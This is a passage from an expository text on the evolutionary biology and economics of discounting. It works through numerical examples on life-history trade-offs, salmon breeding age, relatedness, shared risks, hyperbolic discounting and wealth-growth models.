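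| 0.8 | 0.554 | 0.693 | 4.13 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| 1.25 | 0.355 | 0.284 | 0.048 |

An observer who finds ratios of 0.443 at a cost of 1 and 0.284 at a cost of 1.25 can calculate a slope of −2. Therefore a = 0.5, and δ is the square root of 0.4434, or 0.666.

### The general uniqueness argument

The power function made this easy because it left only two unknown numbers. Robson and colleagues sketch an argument that doesn't depend on a particular formula. They begin with the objection that one optimal choice can't identify a unique criterion, and answer it by letting circumstances vary between individuals.

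In the example, every newborn survives to age one. An individual then divides its resources between early reproduction, which yields u₁(r) offspring, and survival to age two, which has probability p(s). Survivors have u₂ offspring. Each individual receives a random endowment i and a random α, the amount of resources needed per unit of s. It learns both, then chooses r and s subject to r + αs = i. Both i and α can take any positive value and are drawn independently across individuals.

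In a large population, individual luck averages out, and the growth factor satisfies

λ = average of [u₁(r) + p(s)u₂/λ]

For a given λ, the average is highest when each individual maximises the bracketed expression for its own endowment and cost. Each individual then faces the same problem as a shopper with income i who buys two goods at prices 1 and α.

Economists can infer a shopper's preferences from purchases. Suppose an individual must give up α units of r for each extra unit of s. At the r and s it chooses, it is just willing to make that trade, so α gives the slope of the indifference curve, the line joining equally good allocations, at that point. If the data include every endowment and every value of α, the observer knows the slope everywhere and can draw the curves. The curves rank all possible allocations, and any criterion that explains the behaviour must give the same ranking.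 The criterion must therefore be the bracket or some increasing function of it, which means it is unique up to a monotone transformation.

The same choices can still fit criteria that look nothing like discounting. Maximising ln r + 0.443 ln s leads to the same choices as maximising r × s⁰·⁴⁴³, because the first expression is the logarithm of the second. The first puts a weight on a later gain, but the second is a product and has no separate gains to weight. Requiring additive separability, meaning that the criterion must be a sum with one part for each age, rules out the product. Robson and colleagues note that an observer who imposes this requirement, along with some smoothness, can change the criterion only by multiplying both parts by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. The requirement is reasonable for a growing population, because the Euler–Lotka equation is itself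 a sum over ages.

Even so, a unique criterion does not give a unique discount rate. In the example, λ appears only in p(s)u₂/λ, where it divides the number of offspring at age two, so an organism with u₂ = 2.4 and λ = 1.2 makes the same choices as one with u₂ = 2 and λ = 1. The power-function calculation avoided this problem by assuming the same fertility function at both ages. If older parents raised 20% more offspring from the same resources, the calculation would give a discount factor of 0.8 when the true value was 0.666.

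### How much the assumptions matter

If the observer assumes a formula, the full range of variation matters less, and two costs are enough for a power function. Without a formula, the observer learns only about the allocations that individuals choose. For example, with square-root fertility and costs between 0.8 and 1.25, s/r stays between 0.28 and 0.69, and the data contain nothing about organisms that put most of their resources into later reproduction.

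All individuals must also use the same λ, however large their endowments, because their descendants all enter the same population. Kawecki and Stearns (1993) found the same in *The evolution of life histories in spatially heterogeneous environments* for organisms that scatter among good and poor habitats as newborns and then stay there. The best life history in each habitat depends on the rate of increase across all habitats, and differs from the one that would evolve if the habitat were isolated.

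The difference can mislead an observer who compares populations. For example, two isolated populations might both have square-root fertility and p = 0.8, with one adapted to a cost of 1 and the other to a cost of 1.25. The higher cost lowers λ from 1.201 to 1.172, which raises the discount factor from 0.666 to 0.683. The ratio s/r is therefore 0.284 in the first population and 0.298 in the second. An observer who attributed the whole difference between the populations to cost would calculate a = 0.44 and a discount factor of 0.63, which is too low for both populations.

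Risks that everyone shares, such as bad winters, can make the discount factor implied by choices differ from the one calculated from survival and population growth. In Robson and Samuelson's model, if shared shocks change survival by the same proportion at every age, the choices that evolution favours depend on the growth factor the population would have with average survival every year. Long-run growth is slower, because a bad year undoes more growth than an equally good year adds. If survival is 0.9 in half of all years and 0.3 in the other half, a population that would grow by 20% a year at the average survival of 0.6 grows by only about 4%. Its members' choices imply a discount factor of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, while p/λ calculated from mean survival and a long-run census is 0.6/1.04 = 0.58. A mismatch between choices and p/λ therefore does not by itself refute the theory.

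### Measuring fertility directly

Economists have to infer how much a person enjoys consumption from the same choices that are supposed to reveal discounting. Biologists have an advantage here because they can measure how fertility depends on resources, by giving parents more or less food and counting the offspring. Halving the resources leaves 71% as many offspring if fertility is proportional to the square root of resources, and 54% if it is proportional to resources raised to the power 0.9.

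An observer who knows the fertility function can recover δ from a single choice. In the two-age example, δ is the ratio of the marginal returns to resource at the two ages, 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. Variation between individuals then provides a test of the theory. Robson and Samuelson suppose that newborns independently receive different sets of possible life histories. Their choices will differ widely, but every choice should imply the same trade-off between offspring at adjacent ages.

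A discount rate is harder to measure when breeding lowers a parent's chance of survival. Animals in good condition tend to breed more and also live longer, so comparing them with animals in poor condition can hide this effect. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, combined studies of birds in a way that separated individual quality from the effect of reproduction on survival, and still found no evidence of the trade-off. If raising another chick reduces a parent's survival too little to measure, an observer can't compare the extra chick with the lost survival to calculate a discount rate.

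Brood-size experiments can avoid the problem of differences in quality between parents, because the experimenter decides how many young each parent raises. McKinnon, Lagisz and colleagues (2026), in *Trade‐offs in avian parental care*, assembled 313 estimates from 62 such studies, covering 31 species. These experiments can measure the consequences of raising more or fewer young than the parents chose, and the observer needs this information about the alternatives to an optimum.

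### When the population stops growing

Once crowding has stopped a population's growth, λ is 1 and only mortality discounts later offspring. Maximising growth then seems pointless, so biologists often assume that evolution maximises the expected lifetime number of offspring, R₀, instead. *When Does Evolution Optimize?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 1996) treats R₀ as a function of both the life history and the environment, which explains how it can be maximised even though it must equal 1 in a stable population. The established type crowds its environment until its own R₀ is 1, and it is safe from invasion if every alternative has an R₀ of at most 1 in that same environment.

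Where crowding holds the population steady, it makes no difference whether the observer uses lifetime offspring, R₀, or the growth rate, r, because r is zero when R₀ is 1 and negative when R₀ is lower. The choice matters when the observer takes measurements elsewhere, such as in an uncrowded laboratory. Mylius and Diekmann (1995), in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific*, showed that the right quantity to maximise then depends on how crowding limits the population, and can be R₀, r or something else.

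Metz and colleagues give conditions under which evolution maximises r or R₀. If crowding adds the same death rate for everyone, evolution maximises r as measured without crowding. If crowding and the inherited trait affect separate stages of life, it maximises R₀ as measured without crowding. In other cases it may maximise a different quantity, or none. An optimisation criterion exists only if the trait's effects can be summarised by a single number, with higher values improving an organism's prospects in every environment the population could create.

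Their example is an organism that has to decide when to mature. Adults that mature at age T breed at a rate of T − 1, so waiting increases the birth rate but risks death before breeding. The table covers their six kinds of crowding for an organism whose juvenile and adult death rates are both 0.25 without crowding.

| Effect of crowding | Age at maturity without crowding | Age at maturity when crowded | Juvenile death rate when crowded |
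|---|---|---|---|
| Raises all death rates equally | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Raises the adult death rate | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Lowers the birth rate | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| Delays maturity by a fixed time | 5.0 | 11.1 | 0.25 |
| Delays maturity in proportion to T | 2.4 | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| Raises the juvenile death rate | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.72 |

The evolved age at maturity without crowding ranges from 2.4 to 5, although the six populations differ only in how crowding affects them. This age maximises uncrowded r in the first row, uncrowded R₀ in the next three, and neither in the last two.

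Death rates measured in the crowded population explain these ages. Delaying maturity slightly raises the birth rate by a proportion 1/(T − 1) per unit of time, and a juvenile should mature when this gain falls to its death rate. A death rate of 0.48 gives T = 3.1, and 0.72 gives T = 2.4. Proportional delay also gives 2.4 because crowding stretches the juvenile period about 2.9 times, so each extra unit in the inherited schedule exposes the juvenile to the death rate of 0.25 for 2.9 units of time. An observer who knows how the birth rate depends on T can calculate the discount rate from the age at maturity.

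Additional predators could help show which kind of crowding limits a population. If predators add 0.1 to both death rates, the evolved age at maturity stays at 3.1 in the first row, because the death rate from crowding falls by the same amount. Where crowding lowers the birth rate, the age at maturity falls from 5.0 to 3.9. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* also finds that extra deaths strongly affect maturation, and with it body size and lifespan, when crowding acts on fertility. Dańko and colleagues recommend R₀ for populations that crowding limits through fertility or the loss of juveniles. The last row of the table is an exception, because crowding there raises the death rate throughout a juvenile period whose length is also evolving.

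### A test on Great Lakes salmon

*The geometry of reaction norms yields insights on classical fitness functions* (Breck, Simon and colleagues, 2020) compared the criteria using Chinook salmon in Lake Michigan. These fish breed once and then die. A female that waits another year to breed will be larger and lay more eggs if she survives, so her age at breeding reflects a single trade-off between present and future offspring.

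Breck and colleagues estimated each part of this trade-off. About 0.95% of eggs survive to become smolts, the young fish that leave the river for the lake. In the lake, 70% of fish survive each year, an instantaneous mortality rate of 0.357 per year. The number of eggs rises with body length to the power 1.89, and growth slows as the fish approach a maximum length of about a metre.

A female maximising R₀ should breed when the proportional gain in eggs from waiting falls to the mortality rate, so her discount rate is the mortality rate, 0.357 a year. A female maximising r should breed sooner, when the gain falls to mortality plus population growth. Breck and colleagues calculate a growth rate of 0.735 a year at that optimum, so her discount rate is 1.09 a year. Maximising Fisher's reproductive value gives the same breeding age as maximising r.

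| | Maximising R₀ | Maximising r |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate per year | 0.357 | 1.09 |
| Age at breeding, in years | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Length at breeding, in millimetres | 739 | 472 |

The observations are yearly averages for females from 1991 to 2008. Age at breeding was mostly between 2.4 and 3.0 years, while weight varied from about 5 to 8 kilograms with the supply of alewives, the salmon's main prey. The predictions from R₀ pass through these data. Those from r put breeding about a year too early and at a third of the observed weight.

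Breck and colleagues also emphasise that breeding age stayed nearly constant as food varied. In their simplest model, where length increases steadily with age from zero, maximising R₀ predicts a constant breeding age and maximising r predicts a constant breeding size. But the second prediction comes from recalculating r for each level of food, as if that level were permanent. If the same growth factor applies in good and poor years, a fish with any fixed discount rate would breed at the same age in both, because more food increases the number of eggs by the same proportion at every age. The low observed discount rate is therefore better evidence than the nearly constant breeding age.

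Their other evidence comes from hatcheries, where about 80% of eggs survive to become smolts. If 81% survive, maximising r implies breeding at 0.89 years and a length of 163 millimetres, whereas maximising R₀ implies no change in age or length. Hatchery fish breed at about the same age and length as wild ones, which Breck and colleagues take as a strong sign that the salmon do not maximise r. It would be a strong sign if the fish could adjust their breeding to egg survival or had had time to evolve in hatcheries. Otherwise they would follow the rule they inherited from wild ancestors, whether it had evolved to maximise r or R₀.

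A larger difficulty in choosing between the criteria is that, at the R₀ optimum, the estimates imply that each female leaves 5.37 daughters, which no population can sustain for long. Breck and colleagues describe the data as preliminary and do not model crowding directly. If crowding reduced egg-to-smolt survival from 0.95% to about 0.18%, R₀ would fall to 1 and r to zero, and both criteria would predict breeding at 3.1 years. The salmon's behaviour fits a discount rate close to their mortality rate in the lake, but growth maximisation also predicts this for a population that has stopped growing.

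## Evolutionary models of impatience and how they compare with measured rates

Salmon in Lake Michigan breed at about the age we would expect if their discount rate were close to their mortality rate. If the same were true of humans, their discount rate would be much lower than the one economists measure. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates by Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that yearly mortality during human evolution ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds. They compare these with Emily Lawrance's estimates of people's actual discount rates, which are as high as 12% to 20% a year.

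Population growth can't account for the difference. Robson and colleagues note that average growth over 1.8 million years of human evolution must have been almost exactly zero. Even growth of 0.01% a year would have multiplied the population by about 10⁷⁸.

The gap is large in practice. A gain 20 years away keeps between 45% and 82% of its weight at rates of 1% to 4%, but between 2% and 9% at rates of 12% to 20%.

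### Relatedness and the interest rate

Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart argued in 1990 that natural selection favours people who discount at the growth rate of the population they compete with. When growth is near zero, the predicted discount rate is too, which widens the gap with measured rates. In 1994, Rogers pointed out in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* that their model treats parents and children as genetically identical. In a sexual species, a gene in a mother has only an even chance of being in her daughter, so the mother's genes gain half as much from a benefit to the daughter as from the same benefit to herself.

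Rogers considers a mother who gives up some food now so that her daughter can have more a generation later, when the daughter is the age that the mother is now. At the same age they have the same reproductive value and, in a stationary economy, the same wealth. The only differences are that the daughter shares half the mother's genes and lives in a population that has grown in the meantime. If i is the interest rate, r the population growth rate and T the length of a generation, the investment breaks even for the mother's genes when

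e^(iT) = 2e^(rT), which means i = (ln 2)/T + r

In Taiwan in 1906, a generation lasted 28.9 years. With no population growth, the formula gives an interest rate of 2.4% a year. Rogers thought this agreed reasonably well with long-term real interest rates, and expected it to hold even while a population was growing quickly, because preferences can change only as fast as genes do.

Varying relatedness could distinguish the two theories. Hansson and Stuart's model does not include relatedness. In Rogers's formula, the 2 is one divided by the relatedness of giver and receiver, so a woman should want a return of about 4.8% a year to invest for a niece, who shares a quarter of her genes.

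In a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, Robson and Szentes (2008) showed that no particular interest rate follows from this argument. The formula assumes that mothers make such transfers and adjust them until a little more or less would make no difference. But a mother of 20 with a newborn daughter would wait 20 years for the daughter to reach her age, which gives a break-even rate of 3.5%. A mother of 30 would wait 30 years, which gives 2.3%, and a single market rate can't equal both.

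At 2.4% a year, for example, savings grow 1.6-fold in 20 years. The younger mother needs them to double, so she saves nothing. The older mother's savings slightly more than double, so she would want to save more. Neither is at the point of indifference from which Rogers derives the rate. In Robson and Szentes's own example, parents do save for their offspring, but the offspring are younger when they use the savings than their parents were when they saved. The rate at which parents trade their own food for their offspring's then depends on how food affects survival at both ages, not just on relatedness and population growth.

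Robson and Szentes also objected that Rogers leaves out the risk that the daughter will die before she receives the transfer. Their other objection was that he uses Fisher's version of reproductive value, which counts all newborns as equal, although newborns whose mothers have saved for them have better prospects. In their example, parents who maximised Fisher's version would save too little.

### Why sex may make parents more patient

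The factor of one half need not make people impatient. Robson and colleagues studied a model in which each adult divides its food between its newborn offspring and its own survival. A parent passes a rare gene to half of its offspring, whether they are born this year or next, so the factor cancels when the parent compares the two years.

The parent's own body, however, certainly carries the gene. A sexual parent therefore feeds its newborns less than an asexual one does and spends more on staying alive. This raises its chance of surviving to the next breeding season, which lowers the mortality part of its discount rate. Robson and colleagues prove that sex makes adults more patient about food if both kinds of population have stopped growing and newborn survival rises in proportion to the food received. If extra food has diminishing returns for newborns, sex can make adults either more or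 less patient. Comparing sexual species with closely related asexual ones could test this. Rogers's reasoning implies that the sexual species should be less patient, while Robson and colleagues' reasoning implies that they may well be more patient and invest less in each newborn.

Their model could close the gap in a different way, by measuring discounting in units of food. An adult's discount rate for food is the sum of the population growth rate, the mortality rate, and the rate at which the benefit to newborns of a little extra food falls each year. Hunter-gatherers produce more food each year until they are about 45. If they also pass on more each year, an extra meal does less good for next year's newborns than for this year's. Young adults should then look too impatient for their mortality rate, and people past 45, whose output is falling, should look too patient. Robson and colleagues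 argue that real people differ in this way.

This explanation works in the right direction for young adults, but the effect would have to be very large to account for the measured rates. If newborn survival rises with the logarithm of the food received, so that returns diminish quickly, raising a discount rate from 2% to 12% would require transfers to grow by about 10% a year, or roughly twentyfold between the ages of 15 and 45. An observer could test for a smaller effect in societies where output peaks earlier. If output peaked at 30, adults should stop looking too impatient at about that age.

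### Risks that everyone shares

The mismatch that Robson and Samuelson found under shared risks, such as droughts, epidemics and hard winters, could also explain part of the gap between predicted and measured discount rates in humans.

Suppose that good and bad years are equally likely. Everyone survives a good year, and half of each age group, newborns included, survives a bad one, so average survival is 0.75. Suppose also that births would increase the population by a third in a year without deaths. If each individual independently had a 75% chance of surviving every year, the population would stay constant, because 0.75 × 4/3 = 1.

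When the risk is shared, the population grows by a third in a good year and shrinks by a third in a bad one. One year of each leaves 4/3 × 2/3 = 8/9 of the original number, a loss of about 5.7% a year. The average of ln 1 and ln 0.5 is −0.347, whereas ln 0.75 is −0.288, so shared risk lowers the long-run growth rate by 0.059.

Waiting reduces the value of a birth by the same proportion in good and bad years. Suppose a parent puts off a birth for a year. In a good year, the parent is sure to survive, but the population grows by a third, so the later offspring makes up only three-quarters as large a share of it. In a bad year, the parent has a 50% chance of surviving, but the population shrinks to two-thirds of its size, so the expected share is 0.5 divided by 2/3, which is also three-quarters. The discount factor is 0.75 in both cases, which gives a discount rate of 0.288 per year.

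The sum of the long-run growth rate (−0.059) and the mortality rate implied by average survival (0.288) is therefore lower than the discount rate by exactly the amount that shared risk reduces growth. Robson and Samuelson conclude that human discount rates above the sum of long-run growth and average mortality are not puzzling if our ancestors faced shared risks.

Shared risk closes more of the human gap if the population grew faster between disasters. In the example, the correct discount rate within any single year, good or bad, is growth plus mortality. Gurven and Kaplan observed that present-day hunter-gatherer groups often grow by more than 2% a year, and suggested that long periods of such growth may have alternated with rare crashes. Adding 2% growth to mortality of 1% to 4% gives discount rates of 3% to 6%. For a discount rate of 12% with 2% mortality, the population would have had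 to grow by 10% in ordinary years, doubling every seven years. Shared risk can explain why people discount at more than 1% to 4%, but it probably leaves most of the gap unexplained.

Annual censuses that span several population crashes would help to test the theory. The discount rate inferred from choices should match population growth plus mortality, measured over the long run if deaths are independent and within ordinary years if everyone shares the risk.

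### Discount rates that change with age

Real disasters rarely affect all ages equally. Robson and Samuelson therefore add small age-specific shocks and find that discount rates are no longer constant. These shocks slow the population's long-run growth in proportion to the variance they cause in its total reproductive value, so natural selection favours life histories that reduce this variance.

In their three-age example, the survival rate at each age varies independently and by the same amount. Postponing a birth from age one to age two makes it depend on one more uncertain survival rate, and postponing it to age three adds another. Each postponement adds risk in proportion to the parent's reproductive value at the later age. A three-year-old has less reproduction ahead than a two-year-old, so the second postponement adds less risk than the first. The discount rate therefore falls with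 age.

Other shocks instead make the discount rate rise with age. Suppose that only newborns' survival varies from year to year, and that each year's conditions affect the offspring of young and old parents differently. If parents of every age are equally fertile and the population is growing, the youngest parents are the most numerous and have the largest group of newborns. Extra births in that group add the most variance, which offsets part of the advantage of breeding early. This offset is greatest at young ages, so the discount rate is lower then. Robson and Samuelson regard falling rates as more plausible, and include this case to show that the pattern depends on the kind of risk. An observer could predict the pattern by recording how much survival at each age varies from year to year, as well as its average.

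Rogers also found rates that depend on age. In the fuller version of his model, a delayed benefit goes to whichever living family member can use it best, either the investor or one of her descendants. He used birth records from nineteenth-century Utah and a standard mortality table to calculate the rates at which a 20-year-old woman should discount benefits to survival.

| Period of her life | Discount rate per year |
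|---|---|
| Age 20 to 25 | 5.9% |
| Age 25 to 30 | 5.0% |
| Age 30 to 35 | 1.2% |
| Age 35 to 40 | 0.7% |

Her average rate over 20 years is 3.2%, so a benefit at age 40 is worth about 53% of the same benefit now. Rates are low for children and highest for young adults. For delays of more than 50 years, they are about 2%. The peak rate is half the lowest figure in Lawrance's range.

This woman discounts a 20-year delay at a lower annual rate than a five-year delay, as a hyperbolic discounter would. But because the rates depend almost entirely on her age, she will not change her mind as time passes.

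To separate the two explanations, a researcher could ask people aged 20 and 30 to choose between a benefit at age 30 and a larger one at age 35. If rates depend on age, both groups should make the same trade-off. If rates fall with delay, the 30-year-olds should be less patient, because for them the earlier benefit is immediate. A simpler test uses short delays. Many people would wait an extra week for 20 dollars if the wait began a year from now, but not if it began today. Age-linked rates can't explain this unless a person's rate falls steeply within a single year.

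Cyrus Chu, Hung-Ken Chien and Ronald Lee derived a different age pattern from a model with body growth and transfers between generations. Food that a child turns into growth makes it a better forager later, so food has a high return early in life. Their discount rates are U-shaped in age, high in the young and the old. Rogers's rates are low in childhood and peak in early adulthood, so measurements on children and teenagers would help to choose between the models.

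### Unknown hazards and hyperbolic discounting

Another group of theories explains discounting by the risk that the reward itself will disappear. A rival may eat the food, or the person who promised the money may leave town. This risk can be much higher than the risk of death, so it could account for rates of 12% to 20%. But it could also account for almost any other rate, so the explanation is weak without a separate estimate of how often rewards disappear.

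A constant, known risk of loss, like the 10% yearly risk of default in the first section, produces exponential discounting. Said (2018) explains in *Hyperbolic discounting* that the chance that a reward survives for a time t is its discount function. If the hazard rate, the risk of loss per unit of time, is h, that chance is e^(−ht).

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that discounting becomes hyperbolic if the hazard rate is constant but unknown. Suppose that before waiting, the decision-maker considers low hazards more likely than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−h/k). The average hazard is then k. The chance that the reward survives is the average of e^(−ht) over all possible hazards:

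∫ e^(−ht) × (1/k)e^(−h/k) dh = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. Each possible hazard would give an exponential function, and their average is a hyperbola. The discount rate falls with delay because a reward that has lasted a long time probably faces a low hazard. If the average hazard is 0.2 a year at first, it is only 0.067 for rewards that have survived for ten years.

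Other beliefs about the hazard give other curves. If the density belongs to the wider gamma family, the discount function is 1/(1 + bt)ᵃ, which falls more slowly than the simple hyperbola at long delays when a is below 1. An observer who knew the weight at every delay, and knew that hazard was the only reason for discounting, could infer the beliefs. But a pure time preference of 2% a year has the same effect as adding 0.02 to every possible hazard, so choices over delayed rewards cannot separate the two. They do show that the pure rate is no higher than the discount rate at very long delays, because the discount rate falls towards the lowest possible hazard plus the pure rate as the delay grows.

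Guaranteeing the payment is a more direct test. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) distinguish discounting caused by a lack of credibility from pure time preference, which would remain even if everyone agreed that the payment was certain. If people become exponential discounters when they fully trust the payment, then the curvature came from their doubt about being paid.

If guaranteeing a payment doesn't change how much people discount it, the result is harder to interpret, because natural selection may have built the average ancestral hazard into people's tastes. They would then discount even a certain payment as if it might disappear. Robson and Samuelson are reluctant to assume this before checking whether it is needed to explain behaviour. They also object that these hazard models assume evolution maximises total consumption, whereas in a growing population later offspring count for less even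 when nothing is uncertain.

### Preference reversals and early rewards

Dasgupta and Maskin pointed out in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005) that Sozou's model does not explain why people change their minds as a reward gets closer. For example, the hyperbolic chooser from the first section, with k = 0.2, plans to wait for 110 in eleven years rather than take 100 in ten.

Ten years later, both payments are still on offer. Someone with hyperbolic tastes would switch to the 100, but someone who was uncertain about the hazard now has ten years of evidence that it is low. If a single event would have cancelled both payments, the chance that the 110 will survive another year is now 15/16, which makes it worth 103.1, so the person still waits. If the payments could have been cancelled separately, the survival of both is even better evidence of a low hazard, and the 110 is worth 105.8.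 Dasgupta and Maskin write that the person should become more resolved to wait. This is true in the second case, but in the first the relative value of the two payments stays the same.

A researcher can therefore separate hyperbolic tastes from an unknown hazard by offering a person two choices on the same day, one between payments that have been pending for ten years and one between new payments from an unfamiliar source. A person with hyperbolic tastes takes the immediate 100 in both choices, while a person responding to an unknown hazard takes it only from the unfamiliar source.

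Dasgupta and Maskin explain actual reversals by assuming that the time of a reward is uncertain. In their example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a more distant blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, and crows may arrive and eat everything first.

For example, suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 220 and should ripen on day 20. The hazard from crows is 0.1 a day. As seen from the start, each crop also has a 1% chance of ripening on any day before its expected date. The table shows what each bush is worth to the bird if neither crop has ripened or disappeared yet.

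| Day | Value of watching the raspberries | Value of watching the blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 8 | 82.1 | 74.3 |

The bird initially prefers the blackberries but switches to the raspberries on day 4. Part of the blackberries' appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and each day without ripe fruit reduces that chance. The raspberries' chance of ripening early also falls, but this matters less because their value is smaller. Without a chance of early ripening, the relative value of the two bushes would never change, since both gain value at the same rate as their dates approach.

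This bird is right to switch, because switching gives it more food on average. But if it has evolved an urge to switch rather than an ability to calculate when switching yields more food, it would abandon the larger reward for no benefit in an experiment with fixed delivery times.

The explanation depends on which rewards can come early. Dasgupta and Maskin note that if only the nearer reward had a chance of early arrival, it would become less attractive relative to the later one as time passed. A researcher could test this by training one group with early arrivals of both rewards and another with early arrivals of the nearer reward only. The first group should tend to switch to the nearer reward as it approaches, and the second should not. If both groups switched equally, they would be following either a fixed urge or a genuinely hyperbolic taste, but the experiment could not show which.

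Waiting may also cause a direct loss, such as the energy a bird burns while it sits by a bush. Dasgupta and Maskin mention this as an alternative reason for discounting, and it predicts that the size of the rewards can affect the choice. Suppose that waiting uses energy worth 3 units of food. A bird then prefers 10 units now to 12 later, because 12 − 3 = 9. If both rewards are ten times larger, it prefers to wait, because 120 − 3 = 117 is more than 100. A hazard reduces large and small rewards by the same proportion, so multiplying both by ten would not change the choice.

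### Ageing, deprivation and local danger

In 2003, Sozou and Robert Seymour combined an unknown hazard with ageing in one model. A young adult doesn't yet know how dangerous the surroundings are, and each year of survival suggests that they are safer than previously estimated. But the body also deteriorates and fertility declines, which gives more reason not to postpone rewards. When learning has the larger effect in early adulthood and ageing has the larger effect later, the discount rate is lowest in middle age.

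Lu, Lu and Lu (2022), in *Differential Effects of Fundamental and Longitudinal Life History Trade-Offs on Delay Discounting*, found such a U-shape among 242 Chinese participants of different ages. This counts against Rogers's prediction that rates settle at about 2% in old age, but Sozou and Seymour's model and Chu, Chien and Lee's both predict a U-shape. Distinguishing between these two models requires knowing when the early decline ends. A decline caused by body growth should end around physical maturity, whereas one caused by learning about danger should continue into adulthood and be weaker among people who already have good information about local death rates. Comparing people of different ages can't show whether individuals change as they grow older or whether the generations have always differed.

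In the same study, Lu and colleagues also examined participants' childhood environments. Biologists call a life-history strategy fast if the individual breeds early and slow if it breeds later. Participants with slower strategies discounted delayed rewards less, and differences in strategy statistically accounted for links between childhood environment and discounting. On this theory, a deprived or dangerous childhood is a sign that life may be short, and people respond by favouring early rewards as well as early reproduction. Robson and Samuelson cite a related finding by Margo Wilson and Martin Daly that women in Chicago neighbourhoods with higher mortality tend to have children earlier.

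Differences in discount rates between neighbourhoods can fit the evolutionary theory even if differences between countries are small. Rogers changed life expectancy at birth from about 20 years to about 80 and found almost no effect on discount rates. But Rogers compared whole populations and held each at zero growth, so higher mortality came with higher fertility, and the two effects nearly cancelled. A dangerous neighbourhood is only a small part of a population, so its death rate has little effect on the growth of the population in which its residents' descendants will compete, and nothing offsets the extra risk of waiting.

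Deprivation could also make people choose earlier rewards for reasons unrelated to evolved expectations about death. Someone who can't borrow may need the money for this month's rent, and someone who has often been let down may doubt that a later payment will come. If people from dangerous places still discounted more when the payment was guaranteed and they had access to cheap credit, local mortality would be a better explanation. Adults who grew up in dangerous places and then moved somewhere safe could show whether childhood or present danger matters more. They should remain impatient if childhood sets the rate, but gradually come to resemble their new neighbours if people respond to current risk.

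## Models of growing wealth and what a saving rule reveals

People who are short of money may prefer an earlier payment even if they are patient and trust the payer. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2020) derives this preference from the single aim of making wealth grow as fast as possible. This aim leads to one of four discount functions, depending on whether wealth earns compound interest and whether an early payment frees the person to make another choice.

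### One aim and four discount functions

Suppose someone must choose between a payment A and a larger, later payment B, both certain. The wait until A, which Adamou and colleagues call the horizon, is H, and the further delay until B is D. (Here D is a length of time, not the discount function of the first section.) The weight on the later payment is the ratio A/B at which the person is indifferent.

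To compare growth rates, the person needs to know how wealth grows. If it grows mainly through wages and other fixed sums, the growth rate is the dollars gained per year. If it earns compound interest, the growth rate is the yearly increase in the logarithm of wealth.

The person also needs to know how long each choice occupies them. Adamou and colleagues illustrate this with two workers. Denise is a day labourer who does one job a day, so finishing early doesn't bring her next job forward. Fiona is a freelancer who can start a new project as soon as she finishes the last. Denise should measure growth up to the later payment date, H + D, whichever payment she picks, while Fiona should measure it up to the date of the payment she picks.

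If Denise's wealth earns no interest, she compares A/(H + D) with B/(H + D) and always takes the larger payment, so she does not discount. If it earns interest at rate r, the early payment A grows to Ae^(rD) by the later date. She is indifferent when this equals B, which gives the exponential discount function A/B = e^(−rD).

If Fiona's wealth earns no interest, she compares A/H with B/(H + D). She is indifferent when

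A/B = H/(H + D) = 1/(1 + D/H)

This is a hyperbola in D, with 1/H in place of the usual parameter k. With interest and a current wealth of W, she compares

(1/H) × ln(1 + A/(We^(rH))) with (1/(H + D)) × ln(1 + B/(We^(r(H+D))))

When the payments are small relative to her wealth, ln(1 + z) is close to z, so the indifference ratio is approximately e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H), the product of the exponential and the hyperbola.

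The table applies the four cases to a payment of 1,000 dollars in one year, with a later payment in two years and interest at 3%.

| How wealth grows | When the next choice comes | Discount function | Later payment that matches 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| By fixed sums | On a fixed date | No discounting | 1,000 |
| At compound interest | On a fixed date | e^(−rD) | 1,030 |
| By fixed sums | After the chosen payment | 1/(1 + D/H) | 2,000 |
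| At compound interest | After the chosen payment | e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) | 2,061 |

Adamou and colleagues describe the last function as nearly hyperbolic for short delays and nearly exponential for long ones. Its discount rate, r + 1/(H + D), falls slowly towards r. At 3% interest, the hyperbolic term, 1/(H + D), is larger than the interest rate until the later payment is over 33 years away.

### How wealth changes the choice

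The small-payment formula fails when the payments are large relative to wealth. Adamou and colleagues give the example of a choice between 1,000 dollars in one year and 2,500 in two, again at 3% interest and with the freelancer's freedom to move on. Discounted at 3%, the payments are worth 970.4 and 2,354.4 dollars today. Because the second takes twice as long to arrive, the two growth rates are equal when

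(1 + 970.4/W)² = 1 + 2,354.4/W

which gives W = 970.4²/(2,354.4 − 2 × 970.4), or about 2,277 dollars. Someone with less than this takes the 1,000, and someone with more waits for the 2,500. At a wealth of 500 dollars the growth rates are about 1.1 a year for the early payment and 0.9 for the late one. At 5,500 dollars they are 0.19 and 0.21.

An observer who ignored wealth would infer that these people differ greatly in impatience. To give up 1,000 dollars due in one year, the person with 500 dollars would need 4,061 dollars in two years, while the person with 5,500 dollars would need 2,243.

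Adamou and colleagues cite a study by Thomas Epper and others, which found that people with low discount rates tend to be higher in the wealth distribution. But patient people also save more, so patience could cause the wealth. Giving windfalls to randomly chosen people would help to settle which causes which. If wealth reduces discounting, the recipients should become more willing to wait.

A windfall would also help people who wanted the early money because they couldn't borrow to pay the rent. An experimenter could separate this explanation from growth maximisation by also varying the size of the payments. In the growth model only the ratio of payments to wealth matters, so someone with ten times the wealth makes the same choice when both payments are ten times as large. Someone who needs 800 dollars for rent has no reason to follow that pattern.

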